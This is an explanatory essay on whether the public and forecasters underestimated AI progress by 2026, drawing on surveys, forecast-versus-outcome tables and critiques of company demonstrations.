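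The view that AI progress was slowing was wrong about capability. In September 2026, AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous mathematics problems with a million-dollar reward, according to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Formal validation could take several years, but by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was one of the few people who predicted such progress, in a July 2025 forecast that the critic Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy".

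Someone who compared GPT-5 on launch day with GPT-4o was comparing two products, one of which was partly broken. Giving the same tasks to the best models available a year apart would have been a better way to judge the trend.

### What people say AI can do

*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports two surveys from August 2026, in which Anthropic put mostly the same questions to the US public and its own staff. The polling company Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 adults online, and 1,334 employees answered an internal poll. In one set of questions, respondents estimated when AI would be technically able to match a skilled professional at each of eight tasks, from writing everyday emails to making a Nobel-level scientific discovery.

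According to a Korean summary by 박정환 (2026), *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*, the public and the staff largely agreed on what AI could already do, but disagreed about the future and about how much time AI was saving them.

| Question | US public | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Share of own working time AI could cover by 2030, average | 28% | 75% |
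| AI will be able to do at least 80% of own current work by 2030 | 5% | Over half |
| A task now takes a quarter of the time or less with AI | 26% | 59% |

The second and third rows cover only members of the public with jobs, and the last row only those who use AI at work.

If most people judged AI by a weak free model, they should have rated its present abilities well below the staff's estimate. The agreement therefore counts against a simple version of Karpathy's first explanation. But the analysis left out the 12% to 21% of the public, depending on the question, who answered "don't know". People who have barely used AI, the group Karpathy had in mind, may well have given that answer most often. Counting "don't know" as "no" would lower the 39% in the first row to between 31% and 34%. The online panel also excluded people who do not use the internet.

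The difference in time saved shows that people can agree on what AI can do yet get very different amounts of use from it. Anthropic's staff have jobs that suit AI and work where it is widely used. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report that by August, interactive AI agents at the company worked six hours for every hour employees worked.

Sacher and colleagues attribute the disagreement to this difference in experience rather than to different theories of the economy. People who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and this link was about equally strong in both groups. But the disagreement could also have other causes, since people who already expected rapid progress were probably more likely to apply for a job at Anthropic, and employees have an interest in the company's success.

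News may change people's expectations even when the products they use stay the same. When Morning Consult repeated the survey in late September, 44% of the public expected a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, up from 39%. Earlier that month, an Anthropic researcher had resigned, warning in a post on X that AI could end humanity. VandeHei and Allen counted 142 million views of the post. Each survey had thousands of responses, so the five-point rise is unlikely to be chance, but no evidence links it to that post in particular.

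### Whether heavier users expect more

For its *Economic Index June 2026 report*, Anthropic asked Claude users whether their use of AI shaped their expectations. About half said AI could already handle half their work, according to The Decoder's *Half of Claude users say AI can already handle half their work*. That is a larger share than the average US worker expects AI to handle by 2030. Part of the difference must come from who chooses to use Claude, since people whose jobs suit AI have more reason to sign up and those who found it useless have left.

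The Decoder reports that Claude users' expectations about the pace of AI progress were "strikingly consistent" regardless of their experience. People in jobs where AI is used a lot said it could do more of their work, but they expected about the same increase over the next year as people in other jobs.

To measure the effect of the product itself, researchers could give the strongest model to a random half of a group of free users for a month, then ask everyone the same questions about AI. Any clear difference between the two halves' answers would come from the model and not from who had decided to pay for it.

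The public's worries also suggest that most people do not dismiss AI. In late 2025, Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans, and 64% feared that AI would lead to job losses. People would be unlikely to fear this from a technology they considered useless. Claude users worried most about unreliability, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI Unreliability Top Concern Among Users, Reveals Anthropic Study*, which covers interviews with more than 80,000 of them. This may be because regular users run into more of AI's mistakes.

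People can also dislike AI without underestimating it. Pew Research Center found that 56% of AI experts but only 17% of the US public expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years. Someone who expects harm may still believe AI will be very capable.

### Forecasts and what happened

Forecasts are a stricter test than opinions because they can turn out to be wrong. Todd compared 18 months of AI forecasts with the results. The public and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. The table shows some of the forecasts he reviewed, including two of his own, which were higher than most people's.

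| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, in skilled-human time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with help from AI | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
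| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | Median AI researcher: about 2054 | Apparently September 2026 |

Weak chat products cannot explain these errors. The last forecast came from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. They knew far more about AI than a typical user of free ChatGPT, but their median estimate still seems to have been about 28 years too late. Superforecasters, who make a habit of looking for evidence, did no better than the public.

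Todd blames some of his own errors on treating a rise in test scores from 2% to 4% as equal to a rise from 10% to 12%. Test scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve, on which going from 2% to 4% represents about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%. The odds of success, p / (1 − p), are a better guide on such a curve. For example, if a model starts at 2% and its odds double every three months, it will score 3.9% after three months and 84% after two years. A forecaster who adds the first quarter's gain of 1.9 points every quarter would predict only 17% after two years.

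Someone who tries a new model every few months can make the same mistake. A model that succeeds at a task 2% of the time and a later one that succeeds 4% of the time both fail on nearly every try, so the later model appears no better.

Todd argued in 2025 that AI might match human abilities across the board by 2030, so he had a stake in the outcome, though he also lists the predictions he got wrong. Most of the tests he used have checkable answers, and Karpathy said progress was fastest on tasks of that kind. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now.

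### When deployed capability is the better measure

Customers are paying OpenAI and Anthropic at a rate of $100 billion a year, which is hard to reconcile with some sceptics' view that AI is "practically useless", as the newsletter Understanding AI put it. A more serious argument is that, although the models are powerful, people are affected by the products they have and how they use them. On this view, a manager who finds AI only modestly helpful is right about its present effect on the office, whatever the best agent can do.

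Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) make a version of this argument in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They consider AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials will still take years. They treat this as a reason to ask how trials could be faster, not as proof that AI will change little.

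The economic effect is still small because people use AI for little of their work. If 5.7% of work tasks involve AI and all tasks would take equal time without it, cutting the time for each of those tasks by three-quarters would free only 4.3% of working time. Few users save that much. Better models would raise the saving per task, but the total cannot exceed 5.7% until people use AI for more of their work.

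Anthropic's own experience suggests that access to strong models does not remove the limit of human attention. Wilmers and colleagues found that output per person rose as the company's employees adopted new AI tools, but that attention had become the bottleneck. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their Claude agents produced.

Kapoor and colleagues also doubt that test scores measure the abilities most jobs need. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. When they had leading agents carry out AI research projects of their own, expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the resulting papers. The researchers plan to update these first results with newer models. If the results hold up, some of the disappointment with AI in messy everyday work reflects a limit of the models and not just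 an old or badly configured product.

Deployed capability is the right measure for effects that add up over many people, such as time saved at work or the quality of medical advice. It can badly understate what a few skilled users can do, because that depends very little on how the average person gets on with a chat app. For example, a team with a strong model can prove a theorem that everyone can then use, or a criminal with a jailbroken agent can shut down a hospital's computers.

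What free AI products can do today is a poor guide to what they will do next year, because companies keep bringing the abilities of expensive models to cheaper ones. A school that designs its exams around what free ChatGPT can do today may find the exams out of date before pupils sit them.

### Demonstrations that make AI look better

Public impressions can also be too favourable. A company chooses which successes to show, and viewers rarely learn how many attempts failed. If an agent completes a task 10% of the time, a company that tries 20 times has an 88% chance of filming at least one success, but a customer who tries once will probably see it fail.

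In May 2026, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues questioned one such demonstration in *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?* and used it to argue for independent evaluation. An outsider would want to know what counted as a working operating system, how much people had helped, and whether the $916 included failed attempts.

A company's own tests can mislead even when the company has not cherry-picked the results. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor discuss a tool from the medical software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in internal tests but did far worse in hospitals.

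Company leaders' predictions need less discounting, because Todd found that they had been only slightly too optimistic. Events the leaders expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.
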